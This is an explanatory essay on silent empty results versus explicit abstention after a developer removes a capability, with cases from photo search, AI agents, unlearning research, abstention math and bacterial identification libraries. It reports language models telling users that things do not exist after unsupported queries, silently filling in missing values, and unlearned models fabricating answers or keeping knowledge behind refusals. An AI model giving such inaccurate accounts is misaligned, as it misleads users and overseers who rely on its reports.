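# Silent negatives and explicit abstention after an AI capability is removed

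## What silent zero and explicit abstention mean

Developers sometimes deliberately remove an ability from a software system for reasons of security, fairness, law or commerce. They may delete one word from a list of labels or keep a field of science out of a language model's training data. Some users still ask for what was removed. A silent zero is an empty or negative answer to such a request that looks the same as a real negative. Explicit abstention is a displayed message that the system did not or cannot assess the matter. The choice between these designs affects people who act on the answer and people who have to judge the system from outside.

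### Gorillas in photo search

The best-known example is Google Photos, which launched as a stand-alone app in May 2015. It labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures, so that a search for "dog" brought up the dogs. A couple of months later, a programmer, Jacky Alciné, noticed that the app had put photos of himself and a friend, who are both Black, in an automatic album named "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (The Express Tribune, *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'*, 2015) and removed the tag (The Telegraph, *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'*, 2015). An executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces (PetaPixel, *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*).

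In 2018 WIRED tested Google Photos on 40,000 images and found that it recognized many kinds of animal but returned "no results" for gorillas. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023) compared four services on 44 images. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included pictures of all of them. Apple Photos gave nearly the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word printed on it. Both apps could find lemurs. Amazon Photos was too inclusive and returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", while Microsoft OneDrive returned nothing for any animal the reporters tried.

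Google confirmed that it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, so the reporters' results are the only basis for inferring that it did the same. The reporters also showed pictures to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web from a photo. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla. Its "visual matches" for the gorilla were photos of other gorillas, which suggests that Lens could still recognise gorillas and that Google had withheld only the word.

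No later test of the gorilla search seems to have appeared, though the Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later". For other words, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a Reddit user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" fail on his own photos. Ask Photos, the app's newer conversational search, openly refuses such requests, while the older classic search returns nothing. "Hemp" still brings up the expected pictures, and "beer" works normally. The account rests on one user, and Google had not replied when the article came out. If it is right, the same word now produces an explicit abstention in one of the app's search boxes and a silent zero in the other.

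### Found, not found, not assessed

A label search works roughly in two steps. The software first attaches labels to each picture, and a query then collects the pictures with the matching label. After the developer deletes the "gorilla" label, a search for it returns nothing, so a person with five hundred gorilla photos sees the same screen as a person with none. The screen shows whether the app found matching photos, but if it shows none, the user can't tell whether the app looked and found nothing or didn't look.

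The OneDrive result makes a blank even harder to interpret. Its empty page for "gorilla" looked like Google's, but OneDrive also failed on every other animal, so a weak recogniser is a more likely cause than a deliberate block. The reporters could tell these causes apart only because they had tried other animals.

The same problem arises when programs query other programs. In *SilentProbe*, a study of the interfaces through which AI agents fetch data, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent near-identical requests to a commercial people-search service. A request for people with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 records, while one for "vice_president" returned 0, and both replies carried the code for success. The service did not recognise the longer term, but its answer did not distinguish an unrecognised term from a search with no matches. When the researchers ran language models through whole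 tasks, 94 runs ended on an empty result. In 41% of those, the model reported to the user that the thing did not exist. In 12% it tried another search term first, but no retry recovered a real result. Most answers contained some hedge, and the unhedged false negatives came to 28%. Li and colleagues disclose ties to the company whose gateway they used for the tests. The mismatches they found were accidents of documentation and no capability had been removed, but a reader could not tell this from the output.

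Software engineers can keep the third state separate. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, tags every piece of evidence an agent needs as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. A failed lookup may never be recorded as a zero. The error tag would not catch a deleted label, however, because the lookup would succeed and return nothing. To handle this, the method requires a separate decision, based on what the source covers, about whether an empty match counts as a verified negative. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a stricter rule in a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. A score of 0.0 means "certainly a real photograph", so a failed detector must return an empty value, never 0.0. The system also logs any score that is not a finite number as a failure, a check its developers added after a verdict from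 two detectors was mistaken for a consensus of five.

### The terms

A removed capability is something a system could do, or would have learned to do, that its developer has deliberately taken out or blocked. A silent zero is an output for a removed capability that is negative or empty and looks the same as a real negative.

Silent degradation is a worse or substituted answer given in place of the removed capability without telling the user. Anthropic's first safeguards against rival model-building in its language model Claude Fable 5 worked this way. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying they would "not be visible to the user". An accidental case occurred in the *SilentProbe* experiments. The documentation of a car-listing service mentioned only "used" and "new" as conditions, and models asked for certified pre-owned cars sent the request as "used" 23 times out of 23. The service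 returned 21 plausible rows of the wrong cars. Unlike an empty page, such results give a careful user no reason to suspect a problem.

Explicit abstention is an output saying that the system did not or cannot assess the matter. For language models, the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention more broadly as the refusal to answer a query, and includes cautious answers with a disclaimer. It also allows for partial abstention, as when a model declines and then guesses anyway, but excludes ignoring or reframing a question. By that standard, Apple Photos did not abstain when it handled a search for "gorilla" in 2019. According to the blog jarango, the app found nothing, although the library contained gorilla photos, and suggested searching for "Mammal" and "Elephant" instead. These suggestions show that the app could associate the word with animals, but they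 gave no sign that the word was blocked. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also distinguishes abstaining, which means withholding a conclusion for lack of evidence and saying so, from escalating, which means passing the decision to an accountable human.

A standing notice is a permanent statement of what a system does not assess, shown or documented regardless of the individual case. It is useful only if it names the gap. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, the help page for the conversational search, warns that the feature "may give unexpected or inaccurate results" but lists no blocked subjects, so a user whose search for cannabis fails can't tell from it whether the subject is blocked. The absence of a whole feature needs less explanation because users can see it. When Google withheld Ask Photos from Texas and Illinois, as reported in Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos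 feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*, the company gave no reason, but users there could at least see that they did not have it. Users can't see that a single label is missing from a search that otherwise works.

### How developers remove a capability, and what comes out

Whether a gap is silent often depends on how the capability was removed, because each method produces its own default output unless the developer adds something.

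| Method of removal | Output by default |
|---|---|
| Deleting a label from a classifier or search index | An empty result, or the nearest label that remains |
| Deleting entries from a reference library with which the system compares samples | "No match", or a match with the closest remaining entry |
| Filtering a subject out of the training data | A guess in the model's usual form |
| Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or skills | Invented content, broken text or an unstable "I don't know" |
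| Blocking requests with a classifier at run time | Whatever the developer chooses: a refusal, an empty result or an answer from a weaker model |

A model still guesses after filtered training because a standard machine-learning model returns a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out. A gap in the data leaves no marker that the model could display.

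How a model responds after unlearning depends on the technique. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) sort the main techniques into three families and illustrate two of them with Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks. One technique scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject, and the resulting model made up a description of the drug. Another, gradient ascent, pushes the model away from the correct answers, and the resulting model produced strings of repeated symbols. The third family trains the model to reply "I don't know", which looks like explicit abstention, but the model can retain the knowledge and can stop refusing when the user asks again. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the same two dangers, invented answers and knowledge that remains intact behind a refusal,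 in models that handle images as well as text.

A run-time classifier is the exception in the table. It fires on a specific request at a known time, so the system has the information it needs to display a notice. If the user sees an ordinary empty result instead, someone either chose that behavior or failed to choose a different one.

### Why removal differs from uncertainty

Most research on abstention deals with ordinary uncertainty, where nobody knows beforehand which answers will be wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system that can abstain as a predictor *h* joined to a rejector *r*. For an input *x*, the system outputs *h(x)* if the rejector accepts the prediction and a rejection symbol, ∅, if it does not. A perfect rejector would compare each prediction with the truth, but the truth is unavailable, so the rejector has to estimate whether the prediction is wrong. It does this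 by detecting ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, and novelty, where the input is too unlike the training examples.

After a deliberate removal, the developer knows what is missing, so the rejector for photo search could be a short list of blocked words that the app checks before it searches. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. A developer can add one to an existing model without retraining, and it makes clear why the system did or did not give a prediction. Its usual weakness is that it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes, but this doesn't matter when the developer already knows which words to block.

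Explicit abstention has less of an advantage when the user does not name the missing category. A user who types "gorilla" has told the app which category is involved. But if the user submits an unlabelled picture and asks what it shows, the app would have to recognise gorillas to display "this may be an animal that the app does not label". A developer who has hidden only the word, as Google apparently did in Lens, can still show that message. If the recognition itself has been removed, the app cannot tell which pictures are affected, so the developer can only display a standing notice or add a caution to every result.

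Wen and colleagues' scheme shows why a model's confidence score is a poor substitute for the developer's knowledge of what was removed. They score each exchange from 0 to 1 on whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0. When a developer removes a capability for safety or fairness, the reason falls under the values score. But if the developer removes it by filtering the training data, the system has no values check to fail when a user asks about it. Abstention then depends on the confidence score, which can be high even for a subject the model never learned.

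### What users and overseers need

Research on people and machines has three terms for what can go wrong on the human side. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automation did not point it out. Alert fatigue is paying less attention to warnings after many have proved irrelevant.

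A user mainly needs to know whether to look elsewhere. If someone learns that their photo app does not search for apes, they can scroll through the pictures by hand, even without knowing why the app has that limit. A "No results" message gives them no reason to scroll, because it implies that the library has no pictures of apes.

An overseer, such as a safety officer, auditor or regulator, must judge a system's behaviour beyond any single use. That takes more information than a user needs: a list of what the developer removed, the date of each change, and some way to tell a removal from a defect. None of this has to appear on the user's screen. In the gorilla case, journalists acted as overseers by assembling test pictures, and in Google's case the company itself confirmed the removal, which settled the matter. Google had worked on the underlying technology in the meantime, but The Times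 observed that it never let users judge those efforts.

The first argument for silence is that it avoids offence. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had favoured removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to find a gorilla, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion error will surface and do harm. Her argument supports removing the label, but not necessarily doing so silently. A defender of silence can add that a notice about gorillas would remind people of the insult each time it appeared. Notices also distract people who have no use for them. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When the removal is a security measure, a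 visible refusal may also show misusers that they have hit a barrier, and they can then reword the request until it passes, much as the cannabis searcher got through with "hemp".

*Never the Number* (2026) argues that an interface should tell people a system's limits so that they do not have to discover them through wrong answers. Gu and colleagues hold that fabricated substitutes mislead users more than an open statement of uncertainty does. Some experimental evidence also supports disclosure to automated users. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier work in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from making up data after a tool had failed. Li and colleagues therefore ask publishers of data services to distinguish "no matches" from "this filter is not supported here". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, raised the issue of trust in the rest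 of what a system does when he said of the unsolved gorilla problem, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?"

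## What a negative result is worth after a capability is removed

Medicine has a standard way to measure how much a negative result should change someone's mind. It works for any tool that reports whether it found what it was looking for, so it also applies to a silent zero.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, is the rate of negative results in people with the condition divided by the rate in people without it. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains that multiplying the odds of the condition before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and in most circumstances a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against the condition.

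Suppose a developer removes a tool's ability to detect a condition, but the tool still returns "negative" for it. The tool now flags nobody, so its sensitivity is 0. It correctly returns "negative" for everyone without the condition, so its specificity is 1. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, so a negative result gives a reader no reason to change their estimate of whether someone has the condition. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, uses information theory to reach a matching result, that a classifier that puts every case in the same class provides zero information about the true classes.

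### Ten thousand scans

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a tool, and 100 of them show a certain condition. The tool detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Then the developer removes the tool's ability to detect the condition, and the tool reports every scan as negative for it.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present, tool positive | 90 | 0 |
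| Condition present, tool negative | 10 | 100 |
| Condition absent, tool positive | 495 | 0 |
| Condition absent, tool negative | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Risk of the condition after a negative | 0.11% | 1% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.105 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 99% |

Before the removal, 10 of the 9,415 negative scans had the condition. Afterwards, 100 of 10,000 did, which matches a patient's risk before anyone ran the tool. The screen shows the same word, but a patient with a negative result is now about nine times as likely to have the condition. In Hu's terms, the intact tool removed about 41% of the uncertainty about which scans show the condition, and the altered tool removes none.

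Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, rises after the removal. The removal eliminated 495 false alarms but also 90 correct detections, and accuracy weights false alarms and missed detections equally. Accuracy would also rise after removing any other tool whose false alarms outnumber its correct detections, which is common when a condition is rare. Hu proves a related result for a simple case with two bell-shaped distributions: as one class becomes rarer, a classifier built to make the fewest errors tends to misclassify every member of the rarer class, an outcome he calls "Majority-taking-all".

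An overseer watching an accuracy dashboard would therefore see an improvement on the day of the removal. The drop in positive results from 585 to 0 would reveal the removal, but only if the dashboard counts each condition separately. In a tool that screens for fifty conditions, the total might barely change.

The improvement disappears when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. In this example, the intact tool does less harm than the constant negative if a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful (495 ÷ 90), as it would be for most serious diseases.

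### Chow's rule

Selective prediction lets a system decline to answer. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) give two main measures for judging such a system. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, or the error rate if every error counts as 1.

The silent tool does well on both measures, with 100% coverage and an error rate of 1%. A tool that abstains on the removed condition has 0% coverage for that condition, and its selective risk there is undefined because it gives no answers. If the hospital had asked for the highest coverage with an error rate of at most 5%, the intact tool, at 5.05%, would have failed and the silent tool would have passed.

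The classic rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It puts a price on abstaining, and the system abstains whenever the expected loss from its best answer is higher than that price. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version for two classes. Let an error of either kind cost 1, let abstaining cost *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the condition is present. The system then answers

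- positive if *p* > 1 − *c*,
- negative if *p* < *c*,

and abstains in between. After the removal the tool cannot tell one scan from another, so *p* is 1% for all of them and the rule produces the same output every time. At *c* = 0.2 that output is "negative". Abstaining becomes the better choice only if it costs less than a hundredth of an error. With equal error costs and a rare condition, then, Chow's rule favours the silent zero.

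*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form when a limit on the error rate or a minimum coverage replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining. The classifier still abstains when the expected loss on a case is above a threshold, so which cases it abstains on depends on what the loss includes.

Hu gives the thresholds for unequal costs. If a miss costs *M* and abstaining costs *A*, the system should abstain instead of answering "negative" when

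*p* × *M* > *A*.

At *p* = 1%, the tool should abstain if a miss is more than 100 times as bad as an abstention. This also assumes that an abstention is better than a false alarm; otherwise, it could be best to flag every scan. Among the intact tool's negatives, *p* was only 0.11%, so the threshold was about 940 times. If a miss is 300 times as bad as an abstention, the tool was therefore right to report those negatives before the removal but should abstain after it.

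Chow's rule does not distinguish a scan too blurred for any tool to read from a clear scan of something that this tool no longer detects. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, separate the two. They define "regret" as the expected difference in loss between the trained predictor and an ideal one based on full knowledge of how the data arise. The trained predictor abstains when its regret exceeds a set threshold. In their example, a model fits a line to ten data points. It abstains where ten points are too few to place the line reliably, but still answers where the data are merely noisy.

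That suits a capability removed by filtering the training data, because an informed predictor would do much better on the missing subject. But the calculation requires a model that tracks the uncertainty in its own parameters, and it would not detect a deleted label, because deleting the label does not change the parameters.

### Adding the reader

Chow's rule treats the system's output as the final decision, but in a hospital a person usually looks at the scan as well. An abstention can keep that person looking for the condition, even though the system has not found it.

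Suppose readers working alone would find 80 of the 100 cases, but find only 60 when trust in the tool's negative makes them less thorough. Silence then causes 20 more misses. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example, though experiments have measured omission errors with prescribing and mammography software. Readers also lose the tool's 90 correct flags when the capability is removed, but this happens under either design.

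A notice on every scan means 10,000 notices. If it brings detection back to 80%, it is worth showing when 20 misses cost more than 10,000 notices, which is to say when one miss costs more than 500 notices. In general the condition is

*p* × *d* × *M* > *N*,

where *d* is the fall in the readers' detection rate and *N* is the cost of one notice. The threshold is five times higher than the 100 from Chow's rule because the notice changes the outcome for only 20 of the 100 patients. Readers would find 60 of the others and miss 20 under either design.

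The break-even ratio is sensitive to *d*, which developers seldom know. The ratio rises from 500 to 2,000 if trust in the tool lowers detection by 5 points instead of 20, and from 500 to 1,000 if half the readers ignore the notice. If readers never relied on the tool for this condition, *d* is 0 and no notice is worth showing, which is one situation where silence is defensible.

The burden of a notice is also hard to measure. If it were only two seconds of reading, 500 notices would take about 17 minutes, and hardly anyone would accept a missed cancer to save that time. The greater danger is alert fatigue, since clinicians already override many of the drug-safety alerts they see. If 10,000 extra notices made readers overlook 20 equally serious findings elsewhere, the benefit would be gone. Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out that it is difficult to set a penalty for abstaining when it is measured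 in different units from the penalty for an error, as attention and illness are here.

### Requests and background screening

There are 10,000 notices because the tool screens for the condition without anyone asking about it. Far fewer are needed when users request the missing capability by name, as in a photo search for "gorilla", because only the people who make the request see the notice. The list of blocked words that triggers the notice has to include synonyms and common misspellings, or some users will still get a blank result.

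The probability *p* is also much higher, because people tend to search for things they expect to find. If half of those who search for gorillas have gorilla photos (another invented figure), Chow's rule supports a notice when a wrong blank is more than twice as bad as the notice. Margaret Mitchell's point that few people need to find a gorilla is a reason not to worry much about losing the label, but a poor reason to hide the loss, because if few people search for gorillas, few will see the notice.

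Background screening has no query to check. A standing notice in the documentation adds almost no burden, but it helps only the readers who remember it. Instead of showing a notice on every case, the system can show one only where it matters.

### Why a targeted notice needs a detector

As with the unlabelled gorilla photo, the system can limit the notice to the affected cases only if it still recognises them. Suppose the developer keeps the old detector running but replaces its positive result with the message "this tool does not assess condition X". The message appears on 585 scans, 90 of which have the condition. A reader who understands when it appears can work out that the risk is 15.4% with the message and 0.11% without it. These are the same risks as for the intact tool's positive and negative results, so the developer has changed only the wording.

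A weaker detector would reveal less but also be less useful. Putting a notice on a random tenth of the scans would take 1,000 notices and reach about 10 of the 100 patients, so the break-even ratio would still be 500. The ratio improves only if affected scans get the notice more often than others do, and in that case the notice gives some information about which scans are affected.

How much this matters depends on why the developer removed the capability. If it produced too many false alarms, each of the 495 false alarms would become a pointless notice. The photo case would be worse, because a detector that still confused Black people with gorillas would put "this may be an animal that the app does not label" on their pictures, repeating the original insult.

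A developer can avoid the problem by selecting cases using facts the user already has. Suppose the condition affects only the lungs, 2,000 of the 10,000 scans are chest scans, and all 100 cases are among them. A notice on chest scans reveals nothing, because readers can see what kind of scan they have. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a similar medical system that declines to make predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. The table compares the options, assuming each notice raises the readers' detection from 60% to 80%.

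| Where the notice appears | Notices | Misses prevented | Break-even cost of a miss, in notices | Risk of the condition where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 1% |
| Chest scans | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
| Scans that the old detector flags | 585 | 18 | 32.5 | 15.4% |

Sometimes the developer can also limit notices to cases where the missing finding could change the decision. For example, doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If a tool could no longer assess diabetes, the missing point could change the risk category only for patients with exactly 1 point from the other items. Showing a notice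 only for those patients would reveal nothing about who has diabetes.

Ordinary software can do this check by adding up the lowest and highest possible scores. Language models have done it less reliably. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models patient descriptions with some items missing and asked them to choose "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The models were nearly perfect when the descriptions were complete. When the missing items left the result open, GPT-5.2 correctly chose "Unable to determine" only 11% of the time with the basic prompt, and 57% when asked to reason step by step. Under step-by-step prompting, 102 of the 125 errors across all models came from filling in a plausible value for the missing item, in effect changing "unknown" to "absent" or "present" without saying so.

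### Confidence and answerability

Many abstention methods have the model answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. Recent work suggests that confidence often doesn't drop when a question touches a removed capability, so a confidence threshold alone may miss such questions.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how well different signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions in five fairly small language models. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question in the right order. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.54 and 0.67, though it was usually much better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99, but much of that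 came from differences in wording, since a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions, confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 and the internal signal to between 0.69 and 0.73.

Wagner describes a single confidence threshold as a "closed-world rule" because it treats a lack of support as a rejection. Readers can make the same mistake by treating a silent zero as a rejection.

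Most of the unanswerable questions in his main test have no definite answer for anyone, whereas a question about a removed subject has an answer that the model lacks. A smaller test in the same paper is closer to the situation after a removal. It changed only the country in a fixed question, to see whether the signals could identify what a particular model did not know. For questions about capitals, one model's internal signal scored 0.98 and its output confidence scored 0.55.

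Confidence influences whether models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered a confidence signal inside the model Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less often when they strengthened the signal and more often when they weakened it. All of their questions had answers, so the experiment shows that low confidence leads to abstention, but not whether a missing capability leads to low confidence. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), the models' internal activations carried information about which questions were unanswerable, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of those questions on average.

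The evidence for images is weaker still. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested confidence and several other signals on 2,000 examples with InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. None scored above 0.55, and combining them did not help. The result covers only one model, but it does not support using an imaging tool's confidence to decide when to show a notice.

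Telling a model to be careful has much the same effect as putting a notice on every scan. When Wagner instructed Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, up from none, but also 57% of the sound ones. He then used the model's internal signal as a detector to decide which questions should get the instruction. With this detector, the model challenged 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones, so it caught fewer faults but raised far fewer false objections.

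Even a correct abstention may leave the user unsure what to do next. According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), existing methods do not distinguish between a flaw in the question and a limit of the model. A user needs to rephrase the question if it is flawed, but look elsewhere if the model can't answer it.

Developers can train a model to predict its own failures. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had models attempt each question five times, labelled the questions by whether the models could solve them, and trained the models to choose between solving a question and passing it on. With reinforcement learning, one small model made the right choice on 87.8% of mathematics questions and kept its ability to solve them. Fine-tuning on the labels alone left the models with, on average, about a third of their original performance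 in mathematics.

To use this method after a removal, a developer would have to include questions about the removed subject, and the model would learn to recognise them. That may be acceptable for a language model, which can recognise a question about virology without being able to answer it, but recognising the condition is the entire capability that the developer removed from the scanning tool.

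## Bacterial identification without the dangerous species

Many clinical laboratories use a real counterpart to the scanning tool in the last section's example, an instrument that identifies bacteria by comparing a sample's proteins with a library of known species. The standard library often lacks some of the most dangerous species. In Canada and New York City, workers who relied on the instrument handled such bacteria without adequate protection. Their cases help show which exposures a warning could have prevented and which happened too early for a warning to help.

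### How the instrument names a bacterium

The technique is matrix-assisted laser desorption/ionization time-of-flight mass spectrometry, or MALDI-TOF. The *MBT Compass HT IVD User Manual* (2023) describes Bruker's version. The laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample until they form colonies. A worker puts part of a colony on a target plate, lets it dry and adds a chemical called the matrix, whose solvent extracts proteins from the cells. A laser pulse vaporises the dried spot and releases charged proteins. An electric field accelerates them into a tube, where the lighter ones travel faster, so their arrival times give their masses. Software turns the measurements into a list of peaks, compares it with those in the reference library and scores each match from 0 to 3.

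| Best score | Colour on screen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00–3.00 | Green | High-confidence species identification |
| 1.70–1.99 | Yellow | Low-confidence species identification |
| 0.00–1.69 | Red | No organism identification possible |

Identifying a bacterium by MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry takes about 15 minutes, compared with up to 18 hours by older methods, according to *Misidentification of Risk Group 3/Security Sensitive Biological Agents by MALDI-TOF MS* (Pomerleau-Normandin, Heisz and Su, 2018).

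The software can only choose among the species in its library. If the right one is missing and nothing else scores at least 1.70, the user sees "no identification". But if a less dangerous relative has a similar spectrum, the user may see the relative's name, sometimes in green. This error is a silent degradation if the manufacturer left the right species out on purpose.

"No identification" is closer to explicit abstention, but it doesn't give the reason. The possible causes in the manual include a missing reference spectrum, too much or too little material on the plate, unsuitable reagents, tough cell walls and technical faults. In Bruker's own evaluation, 754 of 17,448 clinical spectra (4.3%) got no identification. The manual attributes 740 of these to missing reference spectra or poor-quality measurements, without separating the two.

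Even so, a red result is less misleading than an empty photo search. The worker already has a colony on a plate, so nobody will read the result as "no bacteria". For this reason the manual calls a false negative impossible in principle. It doesn't count wrong names as false negatives. It calls them "incorrect identifications" and says nobody can detect them afterwards from the measurements.

### *Brucella* under another name

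*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a feverish illness that people usually catch from infected animals or unpasteurised milk. They also spread easily through the air during laboratory work. *Delay in the diagnosis of Brucella abortus bacteremia in a nonendemic country* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists four reports from 2018 to 2022 in which MALDI-TOF instruments misidentified *Brucella melitensis* as a species of *Ochrobactrum*, a closely related but much less dangerous group. In one of the 2018 cases, bioMérieux's VITEK MS identified it as *Ochrobactrum anthropi*. The problem was in the library of reference spectra rather than the measurement. *The Development of Diagnostic and Vaccine Strategies for Early Detection and Control* describes an enlarged VITEK MS library, built with 590 spectra from 84 *Brucella* isolates, that clearly separated the two groups.

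Park and colleagues' own patient was a 67-year-old South Korean livestock farmer whose cattle had had brucellosis. His doctors suspected the disease and started treating it, but the hospital laboratory had little experience with *Brucella* and skipped the usual biochemical tests. A different automated system identified the bacterium as *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and the doctors added two antibiotics because of that result. When they asked for a more accurate identification, a Bruker MALDI-TOF instrument gave *Ochrobactrum grignonense* as the best match, with a score of only 1.411.

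The laboratory then compared the same peaks with other libraries. MicrobeNet, a public library run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned *Brucella* with a score of 2.023. Bruker's security library returned *B. melitensis* with a score of 2.29. Genome sequencing later identified the species as *Brucella abortus*, so even the security library had the right genus but named the wrong species with high confidence. The laboratory worker was not exposed. The doctors had suspected brucellosis from the start, and the worker had worn a mask and used a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne droplets from escaping.

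### Why the dangerous species are missing

A species can be absent from a library because the manufacturer restricts access to it for security reasons, or because nobody has validated it for clinical use. Only the first is a removed capability, and Bruker documents a case of it. Its *Notes de publication MBT IVD Library 2023* (2023) describe a clinical library of 4,239 species and other entries, and a separate extension with five: *Brucella*, *Francisella tularensis*, the *Burkholderia mallei/pseudomallei* group, *Vibrio cholerae* and *Bartonella quintana*. *F. tularensis* causes tularaemia, and *B. pseudomallei* causes melioidosis, which kills 15 to 40% of patients. Bruker associates the extension with both clinical microbiology and homeland security, and states that delivery requires an export permit. It warns that the system cannot correctly identify these organisms without the extension.

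The user manual lists the extension as part of the standard package for its version of the software, though it may arrive separately. Bruker's *Microbial Identification* describes a similar arrangement for research and industrial users, with a main library of 4,320 species and a "Security-Relevant" add-on of 12.

Lack of clinical clearance produces much wider gaps. SelectScience's *Bruker announces FDA clearance of Claims 7 and 8* reports that Bruker's cleared American system covers 549 species, far fewer than its research library. Most of the difference is unrelated to bioterrorism. The reason for the gap in bioMérieux's system is less clear, but lack of clearance is a more likely explanation than security. In tests that Park and colleagues cite, its clinical library failed to identify *Brucella*, while its research library identified 56.9% of strains to the genus. A company withholding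 *Brucella* for security reasons would be unlikely to have put it in the ordinary research library.

Laboratories can also get around the restriction. In *Database of MALDI-TOF mass spectra for rapid and reliable identification* (2016), the Robert Koch Institute announced the publication of spectra for highly pathogenic bacteria, and laboratories can search MicrobeNet through an online account. But a laboratory has little reason to look for another library unless it knows or suspects that its own has a gap.

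### The Canadian and New York exposures

Canadian law requires laboratories to report incidents involving dangerous organisms. Pomerleau-Normandin and colleagues reviewed 17 reports from November 2015 to October 2017 and interviewed the people who had filed them. In eight incidents, the interviewees confirmed that a wrong or missing MALDI-TOF identification was at least partly responsible. Three of the eight involved *Brucella*, three *B. pseudomallei* and two *F. tularensis*. Six of the eight incidents exposed a total of 39 workers. The other two were "non-exposure" incidents, in which a laboratory unintentionally possessed an organism its licence did not cover.

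In five of the eight, the device had both a clinical and a research library, but the laboratory was using only the clinical one. The software could not run both at once, and switching took too long for a busy laboratory. The research library may also have lacked the restricted species, as Bruker's ordinary research library does. Pomerleau-Normandin and colleagues do not report the makes of the instruments, so readers cannot tell how many of the five would have got the right name by switching.

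In two other incidents, the person reporting did not know which type of library the laboratory had used. A reference library should be easier to check than, for example, a biology model trained without pathogen data, because the library's contents are a list of names. But publishing that list in the release notes does not help staff who don't know which library they are using.

*Brucella exposure risk events in 10 clinical laboratories, New York City* (Ackelsberg, Liddicoat and colleagues, 2020) covers a larger set of exposures. Eleven confirmed cases of brucellosis between 2015 and 2017 led to 10 events in seven laboratories, with more than 200 exposures. The laboratories used MALDI-TOF in four of these events, which accounted for 84% of the exposures. Those four events averaged more than 40 exposures each, while the other six averaged five or six. No worker became infected.

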